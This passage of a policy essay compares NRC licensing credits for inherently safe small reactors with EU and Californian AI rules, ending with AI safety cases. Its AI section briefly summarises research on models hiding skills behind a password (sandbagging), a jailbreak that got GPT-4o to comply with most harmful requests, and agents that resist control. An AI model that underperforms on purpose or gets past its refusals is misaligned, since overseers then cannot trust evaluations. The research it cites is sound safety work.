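|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Applicants with a NuScale design | TVA, for a reactor at this site | Applicants with small or non-water-cooled reactors |
| Main test | 1, 5 or 200 rem, depending on the accident and the weather | Source term within the permit's limits | 1 rem in 96 hours |
| What is left to decide | The distance at each site | Whether the chosen reactor fits | Which accidents count |

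The general rule sets a single dose level of 1 rem, far stricter than the 200 rem that NuScale's method allows when containment fails. But unlike NuScale's method, the rule has no fixed threshold for including an accident. Two applicants could meet the same dose test after leaving out very different accidents, so the reviewer has to examine the choice of accidents as closely as the doses. The July 2026 rule proposal includes further changes to emergency preparedness.

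### Objections to small zones

FEMA opposed the change while the NRC was writing the rule. A zone that ends at the site boundary requires no offsite radiological plan for FEMA to review, and FEMA saw offsite planning as a separate layer of protection. Commissioner Jeff Baran shared this concern and voted against the proposed rule in 2019. He and FEMA thought safer reactors could reduce the need for offsite plans, but the NRC should not eliminate one layer just because it expected the others to work.

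At Clinch River, the Commission had already denied that a site-boundary zone would remove an element of defence in depth, and said that emergency planning would be "appropriately scaled to reflect the potential hazards posed by the facility". The original 10-mile zone followed the same logic. Planners do not prepare detailed evacuations 30 miles from a large reactor, even though a sufficiently bad accident could affect people there. The advisory committee also described emergency planning as an application of defence in depth, but still endorsed NuScale's method.

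The Commission's answer works well for accidents that the analysis includes, but less well for accidents that nobody foresaw. The calculated hazard does not include those, although an evacuation plan would still help if one occurred.

The protection people would lose without a detailed plan depends on how well authorities could improvise. The plant would still have an onsite emergency plan, and the Nuclear Energy Institute called in its white paper for a certified offsite plan for all hazards and an explanation of how the response could expand beyond the zone. That might be enough for a slow accident in a module that can cool itself for three days. A severe earthquake would be much harder to manage because it could damage roads and telephone networks at the same time as the reactor. If earthquakes do dominate the risk of a NuScale plant, authorities would have to improvise when it is hardest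 to do so.

Critics also object that small zones rely on accident frequencies far too low for operating experience to confirm. An error in one part's failure rate can affect many accident sequences. For example, NuScale's emergency cooling valves have no service record. If they failed four times as often as assumed, the frequency of a sequence that depends on one such failure would rise from 3 to 12 in 100 million, and the sequence would no longer be excluded from the analysis.

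NuScale replies that its method does not rely on frequencies alone. The applicant must always include the design-basis source term, check the uncertainty of sequences near the threshold and review defence in depth. But the design-basis release assumes that the containment works, so including it guards against underestimating how often core damage occurs but not how often the containment fails. Requiring every applicant to analyze at least one accident with a failed containment would close this gap. The resulting zone might still be small, because a module holds so little radioactive material.

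No one can assign a meaningful frequency to sabotage. NuScale allows an applicant to leave attacks out of the detailed analysis if the plant meets the NRC's security rules, including those on aircraft impact and on fires or explosions that destroy large areas of the plant. The company points out that its design has fewer safety systems to attack and puts most of their equipment below ground. This is a reasonable argument that an attack would be difficult, but it does not show what dose people would receive if one succeeded.

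For reactors not cooled by water, the NRC Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards expected applicants to have even less information about the frequency of severe accidents. It thought that engineering judgement might have to replace some detailed calculations, and that reviewers would have to weigh the uncertainty against the smaller releases expected from these designs. To check what a small zone depends on for any of these reactors, a reviewer can lower the frequency threshold tenfold and recalculate the zone. If the distance barely changes, the small zone depends mainly on how little material can escape. If it grows from a few hundred metres to several miles, the developer's case depends on its frequency estimates.

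## Whether licensing rewards simpler designs

A smaller emergency zone saves money only once a plant is running. Developers of simpler designs also hope to benefit earlier, from a shorter and cheaper review. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2021), which campaigns for advanced reactors, wrote that the NRC often took five years or more to review a large water-cooled reactor, and that designs expected to be "simpler, smaller, and safer" would need reviews of one to three years. Recent reviews have been that short, but simplicity may not be the reason, because the quickest covered a more complicated plant than its predecessor.

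### How long the reviews took

The table gives the time from the NRC's acceptance of an application to its final safety evaluation, except for the AP1000, where it runs from filing to certification.

| Review | Dates | Months taken (planned) | Staff hours or fees | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP1000, including a later amendment | March 2002 to December 2011 | 117 | $45.3 million in fees | Design certified |
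| NuScale's first design | March 2017 to August 2020 | 41 (42) | Over 250,000 hours, by NuScale's count | Design certified in 2023 |
| NuScale US460 | July 2023 to May 2025 | 22 (24) | No total given; 8% under estimate | Standard design approval |
| Hermes | November 2021 to June 2023 | 18 (21) | No total given; 6% under estimate | Construction permit, December 2023 |
| Hermes 2 | September 2023 to July 2024 | 10 (14) | Estimate of 10,000 hours and $75,000; 43% under | Construction permits, November 2024 |
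| TerraPower's Kemmerer plant | May 2024 to December 2025 | 18 (27) | Estimate of 27,000 hours and $4 million; 11% under | Construction permit, March 2026 |
| X-energy's Long Mott plant | Accepted May 2025 | (18) | No total given | Still under review in May 2026 |

Most of the durations and percentages come from the NRC's *Licensing Efficiencies*, a web page that reports the agency's performance as of December 2025. It gives savings as a share of the NRC's own estimates, without the hours. The NRC gave its estimates for two plants in letters to the applicants, *Kemmerer Power Station Unit 1 Construction Permit Application Review Schedule* (2024) and *Hermes 2 Construction Permit Application Review Schedule and Resource Estimate* (2023). If the savings were all in staff time, the Kemmerer review took about 24,000 hours and the Hermes 2 review about 5,700. A large percentage may also mean that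 the estimate was too high.

The AP1000 figures come from the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Recommendations for Enhancing the Safety Focus of New Reactor Regulatory Reviews* (2018), which used data that the NRC's chairman sent to a senator. The institute puts the review at 8.4 years, although the start and end dates it gives are nearly ten years apart. The 8.4 years probably excludes the gap between the original certification and the amendment.

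These reviews differed in scope, since a certification covers a nearly complete design, while Hermes and Kemmerer have only construction permits for preliminary designs. According to the NRC's *New Reactors Business Line Fee Estimates* (2025), six completed certifications took between 108,000 and 257,104 staff hours, averaging 179,395. The estimate for Kemmerer was about a seventh of that average and slightly below the 29,104 hours of an average early site permit, which covers no reactor. The NRC has probably become much more efficient, and the permit probably also left a great deal for later.

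*Lessons-Learned from the Design Certification Review of the NuScale Power, LLC* (Bergman, 2021), a letter from NuScale's head of regulatory affairs, puts the company's review at more than 250,000 hours. That would be near the top of the NRC's range. The Nuclear Energy Institute says the design had a third as many safety systems as a large water-cooled reactor, so the hours in this case are clear evidence against the claim that simpler designs get easier reviews.

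### Passive and conventional designs of the same period

The APR1400, a South Korean design that resembles operating plants, is a better stand-in for a conventional plant than the AP1000, whose safety systems are passive. The NRC gave the APR1400 a 44-month schedule in 2015 and NuScale a 42-month schedule in 2017, so the simpler design's schedule was two months shorter.

The Nuclear Energy Institute also lists fees for earlier certifications, adjusted to 2017 dollars. Comparing designs from the same period removes some of the effect of changes at the NRC.

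| Design | Main safety systems | Filed | Fees | Questions from NRC staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABWR | Active | 1987 | $32.1 million | 2,317 |
| System 80+ | Active | 1989 | $24.1 million | 532 |
| AP600 | Passive | 1992 | $41.0 million | 5,005 |
| AP1000 | Passive | 2002 | $55.4 million | 7,022 |
| ESBWR | Passive | 2005 | $78.4 million | 7,345 |
| U.S. EPR | Active | 2007 | $90.6 million when suspended | 8,055 |
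| US-APWR | Active | 2007 | $94.8 million by April 2015, unfinished | 9,044 |

The AP600, the first passive design, cost 28 per cent more to review than the ABWR and 70 per cent more than System 80+. A decade later, the passive AP1000 and ESBWR cost less to review than the two active designs filed in 2007, even though the NRC never finished reviewing the active designs in the period covered. This pattern would fit a penalty for being first, followed by a modest reward once reviewers understood passive cooling. It would also fit a steady rise in fees for all designs, since the two active designs came last.

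Fees rose for reasons unrelated to reactor design. According to the institute's figures, the cost of reviewing an early site permit tripled between 2009 and 2016, although the process had barely changed.

### NuScale's two reviews

NuScale's second review, of the US460, took 22 months, compared with 41 for the first. The US460 was not the simpler design. Its modules are more powerful, and NuScale had added equipment to deal with problems found in the first review, so something other than simplicity must explain most of the difference.

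The state of the evidence may well explain the difference between NuScale's two reviews. According to the NRC staff's *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff's Review* (2022), NuScale had not finished testing some of its most important new features when it first applied, and it was still doing the required piping design during the review. The block valve on the emergency cooling system had not been part of the design that NuScale and the staff discussed beforehand. Tests during the review then led NuScale to change the valve system, and the staff had to review it again. The staff tracked 29 "highly challenging issues", most of which NuScale had worked through by the time it applied for the US460.

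The staff and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had also changed how they worked, doing a "delta" review of the US460 that concentrated on what differed from the first design. The committee reported that this approach cut its meetings with NuScale and the staff by 70 per cent and its letters from 28 to one. The meeting figure is consistent with Bergman's count of about 40 meetings for the first review and the 12 listed in the committee's chronology for the second. The fall in letters partly reflects a change of format, because individual members still wrote at least 16 memoranda on chapters of the staff's evaluation.

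According to the NRC's *NuScale US460 Standard Design Approval Application Review*, the staff sorted the US460 application's chapters by the effort they needed and gave them 8, 12 or 16 months. The staff said that in the first review, reviewers did not always know how much their subject mattered to the plant's overall risk. The NRC had not given NuScale an estimate of the hours that review would take. It exceeded its internal estimates, then drew up new ones for the final phases.

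*NuScale secures NRC approval for second small reactor design* (Camacho, 2025) reported that the NRC finished its review in record time while under pressure from the White House. That pressure cannot explain much of the speed, because the NRC had planned a 24-month review from the start and Executive Order 14300 came only five days before the staff issued the safety evaluation.

The second review was therefore short largely because it built on the long first one. NuScale also requested only a standard design approval the second time, which doesn't require the NRC to write a rule. For the first design, that step took another two and a half years.

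### Separating the explanations

Kairos's two applications show the same pattern as NuScale's. Hermes 2 adds a second reactor and a power-generating system to the Hermes design. The NRC planned to reuse as much of the first review as it could, and granted exemptions to reuse environmental findings. It finished the safety evaluation in 10 months instead of 18. For both companies, the later design was more complicated but went through faster, so the NRC's familiarity with the design affected review time more than the added complexity did.

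The lighter standard for test reactors does not fully explain differences in review time. NRC staff reviewed both Hermes plants under guidance for non-power reactors, while Kemmerer is a much larger commercial plant. The NRC planned 21 months for Hermes and 27 for Kemmerer, but finished each review in 18. The review of Abilene Christian University's small molten-salt research reactor took 21 months, longer than Kemmerer's.

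Kemmerer's review may have been fast because of the political deadline. In June 2024 the NRC planned to finish in August 2026. In early 2025, before the executive order, it told TerraPower that it was aiming for June 2026 and credited "productive interactions" with the company. After the order, it moved the date to the end of 2025. According to Cowboy State Daily's *TerraPower's Kemmerer Nuclear Plant in Fast Lane with Accelerated Permit Review* (2025), the agency cited both the executive orders and the ADVANCE Act, a 2024 law meant to speed up licensing. The staff issued the evaluation on 1 December 2025, eight months early. The NRC had expected to save two of those months before the order and announced the other six afterwards. The order may not account for all six, because a review that was going well might have gained more time anyway.

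Early contact with the regulator probably helped too. The NRC said that talks with Kairos since March 2018 had allowed it to set a short schedule for Hermes. Power Magazine's *NRC Completes Safety Review for Kairos Nuclear Test Reactor Within 18 Months* reported that Kairos credited regular communication, supporting data and hardware it had already built and tested. Both had an interest in giving this account, but it fits the contrast with NuScale, whose tests were unfinished. It also fits the denial of Oklo's application, which failed because the company had not explained its accident analysis, even though its reactor was very small and had few moving parts.

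But early contact also moves work ahead of the official review, so the review can be short even when the whole process is long. Kairos spent three and a half years in discussions before an 18-month review. NuScale spent eight years and $12 million in NRC fees before its first application. TerraPower had 13 separate technical reports under NRC review when its Kemmerer schedule began, and the schedule letter describes these as other work competing for staff time.

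This leaves at least five explanations for only six completed reviews, and several of the factors changed together, so the evidence does not show how much simplicity contributes. It does show that a company's second application goes faster, because this held in both pairs even though the design became more complex. Hermes offers the best hint that simplicity is rewarded, since its low power let Kairos rely on one bounding accident instead of a full PRA, but the rules for test reactors also allowed this.

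Future review times will be even harder to interpret. The NRC scheduled 18 months for its review of Long Mott, which uses helium coolant and TRISO fuel, and 17 months for TVA's water-cooled BWRX-300 at Clinch River. If every applicant gets about 18 months, review times will no longer indicate which designs are easier to review. Staff hours still could, particularly if the NRC published them by subject. Analysts could then check, for example, whether the electrical chapter took less work for a reactor that needs no safety-grade power.

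### Why less equipment can mean more review

That electrical chapter shows how simplifying a design can shift review work elsewhere instead of eliminating it. For a conventional plant, a specialist can check the diesel generators and batteries against established criteria. For NuScale, the NRC staff found that they could not properly review the chapter until they had finished several others, including those on safety systems, instruments and accidents, because only those chapters could show that the plant did not need the power. The staff also had to review NuScale's exemption requests.

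Simplifying part of a design may also reduce the hours of review work without shortening the review. Reviewers work on chapters in parallel, so the review takes as long as its slowest chapter. If ten chapters take 8 months each and two take 16, a developer who eliminates all ten shorter chapters still waits 16 months. To finish sooner, the developer has to simplify the two longer ones, which for a new design usually cover the features that replaced conventional equipment.

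Applicants pay for NRC reviews by the hour. At the 2024 rate of $317, the average certification would cost about $57 million in staff time. Since October 2025, applicants for advanced reactors have paid $148 an hour for certain work. If that rate covered all the work, the bill would fall to about $27 million. A developer paying the full rate would have to eliminate more than half the review hours to save as much. The discount applies to advanced reactors as a class, so it doesn't reward the simplest or best-tested designs more than the others.

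An applicant's own work costs far more than the fees. NuScale said it had spent over $500 million and more than 2 million labour hours on its first application, according to Canary Media's *A small modular nuclear reactor just got US approval*. The labour comes to about eight hours for each hour of NRC review. For every question from the staff, the applicant has to pay a fee and prepare an answer, which may require a new analysis.

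This makes it expensive to disagree. Bergman complained that NuScale often had "little choice but to concede" to keep the review moving, even when its engineers saw no safety benefit in a change. The company did contest the block valve, and waited about seven months for the Commission's decision. Bergman asked for a formal appeal process with a neutral decision-maker. The NRC staff rejected the idea, saying that applicants could already take disputes to senior managers or the Commission and that formal appeals would take more time and money.

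The first company to use a new feature pays to settle questions of principle, and later applicants can cite the answers. Once the NRC had agreed that a passive plant might not need safety-grade power, the next applicant could start from that position. Because competitors share the benefit, companies have less incentive to go first. Congress has partly addressed this by offering an award to cover the licensing costs of the first applicant to complete licensing under Part 53.

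Part 53 makes it harder to benefit from earlier work, though. According to the Breakthrough Institute, an applicant under the new rule may reuse technical information from a Part 50 or 52 review but may not directly cite the approval. A company that has already received credit for a feature may have to argue for it again. This seems a poor choice, because familiarity is the only advantage clearly visible in the review times.

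### Too little credit, or credit too soon

The industry complains that NRC reviewers do not adjust their effort to the hazard. The Nuclear Energy Institute argued in 2018 that safer designs had required at least as much detail as the previous generation. It described staff who asked for information that was already in the application, reopened questions the NRC had settled, and ran audits without a clear scope. At the time, NuScale expected its fees to reach $55 million to $65 million, excluding the $12 million for earlier discussions. The NRC had originally forecast $40 million.

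According to Bergman, NRC staff wanted design details for the radiation shielding around pipes where they pass through a wall, although they had let earlier applicants leave these until later. He adds that NuScale had to analyse accidents far rarer than one in a million per year, including some that would not have damaged the core. He blames this partly on the many NRC rules that use the word "credible" without defining it.

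The two sources are not independent, since the Nuclear Energy Institute thanks Bergman as a significant contributor to its report. The institute's central argument is that a design with a third as many safety systems should be much cheaper to review, which assumes that review effort depends on the number of systems. But much of the effort on NuScale went into new valves, boron and unstable flow, and removing pumps did not reduce any of these problems.

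The Breakthrough Institute objects both to how reviews are conducted and to the rules themselves. In *Lessons from NuScale's Design Certification Process*, it noted that NuScale had needed a 12,000-page application for a smaller version of a familiar type of reactor, and it expected less familiar designs to fit the rules even worse. It thinks Part 53 fixes only some of this. The new rule still limits how far a design can rely on any single feature, which the institute says can force developers of inherently safe reactors to add safety layers that barely change the risk.

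This last argument is right about the risk that a PRA calculates. If a small core loses its heat through the vessel wall, adding a backup heat exchanger will hardly change that risk. But the NRC requires the extra layer in case the calculation is wrong, so the calculation cannot show that the layer is unnecessary. The institute would have a stronger argument if it cited tests on whole reactors, such as those on EBR-II.

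The Union of Concerned Scientists makes the opposite complaint, that the NRC gives credit before developers have proved their claims. Edwin Lyman's objection to the Kemmerer permit is an example. The Institute for Energy and Environmental Research (IEER), another US critic of the industry, had similar worries about NuScale. IEER (2023) said that serious safety concerns and rising costs persisted throughout NuScale's licensing process.

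NuScale's history gives this view some support, because the NRC certified the first design with the boron and steam generator problems unresolved. NuScale addressed them in the US460 before anyone had built a plant, so the early approval harmed nobody. A construction permit offers weaker protection, because the owner may have spent billions by the time the test results arrive.

Both complaints can be correct about the same review. The staff may have spent too long on shielding around pipes and still accepted too little evidence on how often an emergency valve would fail. Spending fewer hours overall would fix only the first problem and could make the second worse. Bergman called the ACRS's review "unnecessarily broad and burdensome," but that breadth brought the boron problem to light. A better reform would move effort from minor details to the few features on which most of the credits depend.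 The NRC has taken steps in that direction by listing difficult issues for NuScale and sorting US460 chapters by effort.

### Regulators that rank safety measures

US policy encourages inherent safety but does not require a developer to prefer it. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation comes closer to doing so in its Safety Assessment Principles, which its inspectors use to judge safety cases. Principle EKP.1 makes an inherently safe design the underlying aim, as far as the plant's purpose allows. The guidance under EKP.5 then sets an order of preference for safety measures:

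1. passive measures that need no control system or human action
2. equipment that starts automatically
3. equipment that people must start
4. procedures
5. measures that limit the harm after an accident

British law requires operators to reduce risks to as low as reasonably practicable. Because of this requirement and the ranking, a developer in Britain who relies on diesel generators can expect regulators to ask why a passive system would not have been practicable, whereas in the United States NuScale had to justify leaving out safety-grade power. The developer of a passive system still has to prove that it works, so the ranking affects the choice of design more than the amount of evidence required.

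It is hard to find a case in which the ranking clearly changed a reactor's design. The best-known change from a British design assessment was to the EPR, a large French reactor with mainly active safety systems. Inspectors were concerned that its computerised control systems depended too much on one another, and the vendors agreed to add a backup that did not use computers. This improved defence in depth by adding equipment, which is almost the opposite of inherent safety. Developers may well consider the ranking before they submit a design, but there is little public record of these early choices.

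The ranking has not obviously shortened reviews either. The EPR and the passive AP1000 both entered the British process in 2007, but the EPR finished in December 2012 and the AP1000 in March 2017. The comparison is unfair to the AP1000 because Westinghouse paused work on the assessment for several years.

The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission uses a graded approach, in which the amount of analysis and documentation it expects depends on the risk. In principle, this directly rewards a small, simple reactor. Ontario Power Generation applied in October 2022 to build a BWRX-300 at Darlington and received its licence in April 2025, about 29 months later. The NRC planned 17 months for the same type of reactor at Clinch River. This suggests that a graded approach does not guarantee a fast review. It does not show that the approach is slower, because the two periods have different start and end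 points and the American reviewers could draw on Canadian work.

Canada's optional pre-application review for reactor vendors includes something NuScale wanted, a procedure for escalating disputes through successive levels of management within fixed times. Bergman considered this better than the American arrangement but still wanted a neutral person to decide disputes.

### The cancelled plant in Idaho

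A developer that receives every regulatory credit must still finance and sell the plant. NuScale's first customer was to be Utah Associated Municipal Power Systems, a group of local utilities that planned 12 modules at Idaho National Laboratory. In August 2020, as the NRC was finishing its review, the group told NuScale that the first module would start in 2029 instead of 2026. One member, the city of Logan, voted to leave because of rising costs, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC nears completion of NuScale SMR design review*.

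The project then switched to six of the larger modules, with a total output of 462 megawatts. These needed a new approval, so the certification that took effect in February 2023 was of little direct use to the project. The NRC accepted the US460 application on 31 July 2023. Power Magazine's *Two Big Nuclear Regulatory Milestones for Idaho NuScale SMR Project* reported that the project asked to begin early construction work the same day. By then the project's target price for electricity had risen from $58 to $89 per megawatt-hour, even after federal subsidies. Too few utilities signed up, and NuScale and the group cancelled the project in November.

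A rough calculation shows that the cost of review was small by comparison. Running 95 per cent of the time, the plant would have produced about 3.8 million megawatt-hours a year, so a rise of $31 per megawatt-hour comes to about $119 million a year. The $67 million to $77 million that NuScale expected to pay the NRC for its first design, including the early discussions, equals seven or eight months of that increase. Ignoring interest, the full $500 million for the application would add about $3 per megawatt-hour if spread over 40 years of output from this one plant, or about 30 cents if spread over ten such plants.

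The credits also save money on the plant, because the owner does not have to buy and maintain safety-grade generators or fund evacuation planning for a wide area. But the small core that helps earn the credits brings in less revenue from electricity to pay for the building, staff and pool. NuScale responded by raising the power of each module by more than half, which provided more electricity to sell but used up some of the safety margin behind the credits and required a second review. NuScale was still looking for its first American customer when the NRC approved the higher-power design, according to Utility Dive.

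## What a comparable AI regime could credit

Companies in Europe and the United States can release an AI model without anything like an NRC licence, so regulators have fewer requirements to relax. The European Union does impose safety duties on developers of the most capable models, and its rules treat some models and uses more lightly than others. A regulator that wanted to credit inherent safety in AI could start from these provisions. It would then have to decide which features of an AI system are comparable to a small core or a heat-resistant fuel coating, and what evidence would prove that they work.

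### Relief that AI rules already grant

| Rule | What earns lighter treatment | What the developer can skip |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, reference models | Being no more dangerous than an accepted model | Outside evaluation and some reporting |
| EU code of practice, security | Being less capable than a model anyone can download | Protecting the model against theft |
| AI Act, compute threshold | Using no more than 10²⁵ operations in training | The presumption that the model poses systemic risk |
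| AI Act, Article 6(3) | Doing only a narrow or preparatory task | Most duties for high-risk systems |
| California's SB 813 | Having an audit | Nothing automatically |

The closest match to a regulatory credit is in the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can choose to follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. The safety chapter, which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues drafted, applies to models that pose "systemic risks", such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Before releasing such a model, the developer normally has to let independent experts test it for each of these risks. The developer can skip this testing if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model.

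A reference model must usually have completed the full risk assessment, with a report to the EU's AI Office. A model that was on the market before the code came out in July 2025 can also serve, even without such an assessment, unless there are reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

- The developer does not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
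- The new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, apart from increases too small to matter.
- The developer knows of no difference in design, tools or safeguards that would materially raise the risk.

Siméon Campos, founder of the non-profit SaferAI, explained the rule in *The EU Code of Practice* using Anthropic's models as an example. If Anthropic had shown that its largest model, Opus, was safe, it could claim lighter treatment for the smaller Sonnet, as long as Sonnet had similar safeguards.

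Developers are exempted from outside testing one risk at a time, so a developer might skip the testing for biology and still need it for cyberattacks. To skip the six-monthly update of its safety report as well, the developer has to meet the conditions for every risk it has identified. It must still run the benchmarks and justify the comparison in the report. If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

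This relief depends on similarity to an accepted model, much as the NRC concentrated on what had changed in its second NuScale review. It does little for a newcomer with an unusually safe design, because a developer must know the reference model in detail, which usually means having built it. Small increases could also add up if each lightly tested model became the reference for the next, with ten increases of 2 per cent compounding to about 22 per cent. The code seems to prevent this by requiring newer reference models to complete the full assessment, though it does not address the case directly.

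One of the code's introductory recitals comes closer to crediting inherent safety. It states that developers will often need state-of-the-art methods unless a simpler method can "conclusively" rule out the risk, but the code does not define what would be conclusive. The code's security exemption is based instead on the reasoning that stealing a model adds little danger if a stronger one is already free to download, so the exempt model may be as hazardous as before.

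A regulator can check the AI Act's compute threshold, like Part 57's proposed fuel limit, without trusting the developer's risk analysis. But the threshold is a poorer guide to the hazard. The amount of fuel in a reactor limits how much radioactive material it can release, whereas a developer with better data or training methods can get a more dangerous model from the same amount of computing. The threshold may also cover too many models. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the code's chairs wrote that they had drafted the chapter for 5 to 15 companies, while estimates suggested that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years.

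A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue under Article 52 that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. This is the Act's nearest equivalent to an NRC exemption. An inherent safety feature could in principle support the argument. The chairs wanted the Commission to create a quick and reliable procedure for making it.

The Act also defines systemic risk relative to the most advanced models, whereas the NRC's dose limits do not depend on other companies' reactors. According to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which shows the law as amended in July 2026, the risk must be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model could therefore leave the category because competitors overtake it, without becoming any safer.

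Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act exempts some AI systems in sensitive areas, such as recruitment, education and credit scoring, from most of the duties for high-risk AI. To qualify, a system must not profile people, must pose no significant risk, and must meet a further condition, such as performing a narrow procedural task (detecting duplicate applications, for example) or preparing material for a human assessment.

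The developer decides whether the exception applies and documents its reasons. No regulator approves the claim in advance, which makes the public register important. The European Commission had proposed reducing the registration burden for these systems, according to a Council of the EU document. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from the digital rights network EDRi, reports that the final agreement kept registration but cut the information developers must provide. Outsiders will therefore see less of the reasoning than they do for an NRC exemption. The duties will not apply to stand-alone high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026).

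An early draft of California's SB 813 offered much more. It would have given developers a defence against liability when sued for harm caused by a certified model. Legislators weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to rebut, and later removed that too, as the drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. The law the governor signed on 9 September makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a lawsuit, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Audits are voluntary, and the state has until 2028 to set criteria for designating expert auditors.

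The June draft also included an "advanced safety standard" for systems that substantially exceed the legal minimum (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813*, 2026). This standard might have given developers a reason to choose safer designs. The final law defines the audit as a check of the internal controls a developer needs to comply with state law, so the audit gives developers no direct benefit for making a model safer by design.

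### A dangerous capability that is absent

A model that cannot help with a biological attack is the nearest AI counterpart to a plant with nothing combustible in it. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "inability argument" for the argument that a system is too weak to cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) develops such an argument for cyberattacks. The developer describes how an attacker might use the model, breaks each attack into tasks, designs tests that stand in for those tasks, and shows that the model fails them. The argument does not hold if the developer misses an attack, if a test is harder than the real task, or if a better tester could have got the model to succeed.

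Testers call this last problem under-elicitation. A model may fail because the request is badly worded, because its developer trained it to refuse, or because it deliberately underperforms. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to hide a skill unless the prompt contained a password. Further training (fine-tuning) on a few good examples often recovered the skill without the password. A developer making an inability argument therefore needs to try fine-tuning as well as prompts.

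A model's refusal to help with a harmful request is much weaker evidence of safety than an inability to help. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) got OpenAI's GPT-4o to comply with 89 per cent of harmful requests by trying up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of each. The model still has the knowledge needed to help when an attacker gets past its refusal, so refusal training is closer to a reactor's valve than to an inherent safety feature.

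Most inability arguments also stop holding as models improve. If a model fails at a dangerous task only because it is not yet good enough, its successor may succeed. A developer who wants lasting credit has to make the model incapable by design, for example by removing hazardous material from the training data.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering training data could keep language models from learning about biological weapons. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (word fragments). They used a list of technical terms to find documents that might help with such weapons, and a trained classifier to select which of those to remove. The filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computing needed for training. The filtered models did little better than guessing on questions about the removed subjects,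 but performed as well as unfiltered models on unrelated ones.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. By their measure, the filtered models resisted this fine-tuning more than ten times better than models with safeguards added after training. But the filtered models could use the missing information when the researchers supplied it in the prompt, and an attacker could supply it through a web search tool.

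These models are small by current standards. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training one took about 2 × 10²² operations, less than 1/400 of the AI Act's threshold. A much larger model might work out some of the missing knowledge from harmless chemistry and biology texts. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) offers some reassurance. It used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in and removed individual tokens as well as whole documents. Filtering became more effective as the models grew, and in medicine the largest filtered model performed like an unfiltered one trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing. Those models were also small, so the trend may not hold at the size of a commercial system.

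Filtering looks less robust in models trained on genetic sequences. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning could quickly restore some of the excluded knowledge, and that the filtered models seemed to retain useful signals. One plausible reason is that related organisms share patterns, so a model can learn about a dangerous virus from relatives left in the training data, whereas a laboratory protocol is harder to guess from other text. Evidence that filtering works in one type of model therefore doesn't automatically support a credit for another.

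### A narrow task

Narrowness can remove hazards outside the task, but only if it is built into the system. A classifier that can output only one of five labels cannot write malware, and a reviewer can confirm this by inspecting the program, without guessing what an attacker might try. A general-purpose model instructed to sort documents keeps all its other abilities, and anyone who gets around the instructions can use them. Both systems could qualify under Article 6(3), because the exception depends on the system's purpose.

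Even a truly narrow system can be dangerous within its task. The genetic models that Wei and colleagues tested are much narrower than a chatbot, but the hazard comes from the subject they cover. A five-label classifier can also do serious harm if one label is "reject" and an employer acts on it automatically.

The developer can lose the benefit without changing the model if the way it is used changes. A system that flags duplicate applications for a clerk has a different function once the employer starts deleting whatever it flags. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who has assessed software for nuclear plants, proposed that developers define an operational design domain. The term comes from automated driving and refers to the conditions in which a system is meant to work. A regulator could tie the credit to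 that domain, and a user who operated the system outside it would lose the credit.

### A formally verified interface

Some AI systems can affect the world only through a small conventional program. Suppose an AI model recommends insulin doses, and a simple controller refuses any command above 2 units an hour. Engineers can prove mathematically that the controller never passes on a higher dose. The proof holds however capable or hostile the model is, because it doesn't rely on any assumptions about the model. This feature gives the strongest evidence of the four.

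Formal verification also takes a lot of work and is best suited to small programs. *seL4* (Klein et al., 2009) reports the verification of the core of an operating system, about 8,700 lines of code. The proof ran to roughly 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years. No one can currently do the same for the full behaviour of a large language model, so the developer has to verify the barrier around it instead.

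*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) found 16 bugs in three verified systems. Most occurred where verified code interacted with ordinary software, and others were in the specifications or the verification tools. In the insulin example, the proof would not help if the model could reach the pump through a maintenance port, or if 2 units an hour were too much for a sleeping patient. A reviewer should therefore spend most of the time checking the specification and looking for other routes out of the system.

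A verified interface suits AI that operates machinery but offers little for a general chatbot, whose output is advice or conversation. A controller can check a number against a limit, but nobody has a mathematical definition of a misleading answer that a proof could use.

### A non-agentic design

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed removing a different hazard, AI agents that could pursue their own goals and resist human control. Their alternative, "Scientist AI", would have one part that develops theories to explain data and another that answers questions using those theories. Both would express uncertainty as probabilities. The system would have no goals in the world and very limited means of acting on it. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the idea.

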